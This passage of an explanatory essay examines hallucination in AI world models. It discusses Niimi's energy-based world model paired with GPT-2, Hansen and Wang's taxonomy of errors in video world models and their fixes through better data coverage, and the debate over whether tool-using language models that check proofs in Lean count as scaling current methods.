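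The world model is a Deep Boltzmann Machine, an older type of neural network that gives every combination of features a number called its energy. In its simplest form, with one hidden layer, the energy is:

E(v, h) = −vᵀWh − bᵀv − cᵀh

The list v contains visible features such as brand, price tier and star rating, and h contains hidden features that the network learns. Training sets the weights W, b and c so that combinations common in the data have low energy. The probability of a combination with energy E is proportional to e^(−E), so a combination whose energy is 2 lower than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

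The network learned some sensible facts about the phone market from about 53,000 Amazon reviews. Changing an Apple phone's price tier from middle to entry level raised the energy by 7%, while the same change for a minor brand lowered it by 1%. An adapter, another small network, then turned the hidden features into input for GPT-2, which wrote the review. Niimi did not train GPT-2 further, so the information it received about each phone and customer came from the world model and a short prompt.

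This system predicted real reviews better than three alternatives did. Its cross-entropy loss was 3.32, compared with 3.52 when the adapter received the features directly, without the world model. The lower loss does not show that the generated reviews were more accurate. Niimi measured how similar they were to real reviews but did not check whether their claims were correct.

The choice of language model also limits what the experiment can show. Niimi chose GPT-2, which dates from 2019, because the leading models may already contain world models of their own, which would make it hard to tell what the separate one added. This is good experimental design, but it leaves open whether a separate world model would add anything to a current system. Niimi also cites research that treats hallucination as a structural limitation of language models, but an experiment with GPT-2 can't show that such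 a limitation persists at every scale.

A more basic difficulty with using energy to detect hallucinations is that high energy marks a combination as implausible, but hallucinations are usually plausible. A model trained on millions of birthdays would give almost the same energy to every date a stranger might have been born on. It could reject February 30, but not the 364 ordinary dates that are wrong.

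Other hybrids use the world model to help with reasoning. Zidan and colleagues describe LCDrive, a driving system that alternates between proposing an action and predicting its result, so it can compare possible futures before choosing an action. Another system, FutureX, turns on its world model only when the traffic is complicated. Such designs resemble the online shopping agents that did better when they could simulate a purchase first. But a simulation helps only if it is accurate, and learned simulations can also make wrong predictions with high confidence.

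### When world models hallucinate

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, June 2026) examines errors in a world model that generates video of what would happen if a robot or game character took a given action. Hansen and Wang say the model hallucinates when its video looks fluent and plausible but no longer matches reality.

They assembled a dataset of 427 hours of video covering 210 tasks, from simulated robots to Atari games, with a record of every action. Each task also had a working simulator, so they could collect new data. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for later tests. The model hallucinated in three ways:

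- **Perceptual:** it misrepresents the scene before predicting anything. Shown a maze that was not in its training data, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze that it has seen before.
- **Action-ignoring:** it produces a believable future that hardly depends on the action. Hansen and Wang detected this by swapping actions between videos and checking whether the prediction error rose.
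- **Scene-diverging:** the prediction breaks away from what is physically possible. In the game Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

The errors were concentrated in situations that the training data covered thinly. Twenty of the tasks supplied 26% of the frames, while another 20 supplied only 0.7%. Language models also tend to invent details about things that rarely appear in their training data.

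Hansen and Wang also found three warning signs that could be measured while the model was running. One was disagreement between several predictions of the same next moment, similar to the different dates produced by repeated questions about Adam Kalai's birthday. Each sign correlated strongly with the actual errors, with a magnitude of about 0.8.

Rebalancing the training reduced all three signals. Hansen and Wang drew every task with equal probability, rather than every frame, so rare tasks came up more often. Measured against a video that repeats its last frame, the predictions improved modestly, by 0.88 decibels, which corresponds to a squared error about 18% lower.

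New data mattered more for unfamiliar tasks. This table shows how well a planner that used the world model did on the ten tasks left out of the original training, on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot or character that acted at random scored 0.12:

| Extra training data for each task | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| 50 recordings of random actions | 0.23 |
| 50 recordings chosen with a hallucination signal | 0.33 |
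| 50 recordings of people playing | 0.36 |
| 50 recordings of an expert program | 0.36 |
| All sources combined | 0.39 |

For the third row, the system looked for actions whose results the model was likely to get wrong, then tried them in the simulator and learned from what happened. This worked almost as well as human play. The scores come from only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

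Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is mainly a problem of data coverage, not architecture. Their evidence that coverage matters is strong. But they studied one main design at one size, so they can't rule out that another design would do better with the same data. Their tasks were also all simulated.

Nobody has shown that predicting embeddings removes the weakness Hansen and Wang found. LeCun could reply that he advises against video generators, and a JEPA can't draw the wrong walls because it doesn't draw images. But its encoder could still give an unfamiliar maze nearly the same embedding as a familiar one, and its predictor could still ignore an action or accumulate errors over a long plan. Maes and colleagues say their method needs training data with sufficient coverage and works less well when the data lack variety.

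### Do tools and checkers count as current methods?

The most accurate systems of late 2026 already combine several parts. A language model writes Python code, searches the web and submits proofs to Lean, then revises its work based on the results. Supporters and critics of scaling both see this as evidence for their side.

Zhu gives a reason to call a model's use of Lean a success for scaling. Text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, so predicting the next token can teach a model about both. Completing "She dropped the glass, and it" requires some idea of what happens to a dropped glass, and completing a recipe requires choosing an action that serves a goal. Zhu thinks that training through interaction can strengthen what a model learns this way, and lists tool use among the abilities of models trained by next-token prediction, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.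 On this view, sending a proof to Lean is another action the network has learned to take.

In July 2025 Marcus argued that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated the neurosymbolic approach, because they did better when they could write and run code. Python's arithmetic can be trusted because the interpreter follows exact rules that people wrote. Similarly, Kambhampati has long said that language models need external verifiers.

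Each side is right about part of the system. Proof checkers have existed for decades, and none found a proof of local smoothing. The proof came when language models had become good enough to propose one, so the improvement in the network made the discovery possible. But we can be nearly certain that the proof is correct because Lean checked it.

The proposed alternatives also overlap with current methods. LeCun's planner is an ordinary search program built around a learned network. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a world model for images, video and 3D scenes that is built largely by the methods LeCun criticises. The model is partly autoregressive, meaning that it generates each new part from what came before, as a language model does. World Labs pretrained it from scratch and says that it improves with more computation.

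The mildest form of the sceptics' claim is that language models can become reliable enough, but only with the help of other components. Whether this is true depends on what "current methods" means. If the term covers only the training of the network, then Lean, a search engine and a database are other components, and the claim is true of work such as checking long new proofs or reporting obscure facts, at least where abstaining is not good enough. If the term also covers the tools that a network has learned to use, then current methods produce trustworthy answers with these tools, and the claim is false for that work.

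No experiment can settle this question of definition, because both sides agree about what the systems do. The definition does not matter for tasks that nobody has built a reliable check for, such as reading a cluttered picture or deciding which medical guideline fits a patient. On those tasks, the two sides disagree about how far the network's own error rate will fall, which can be measured.
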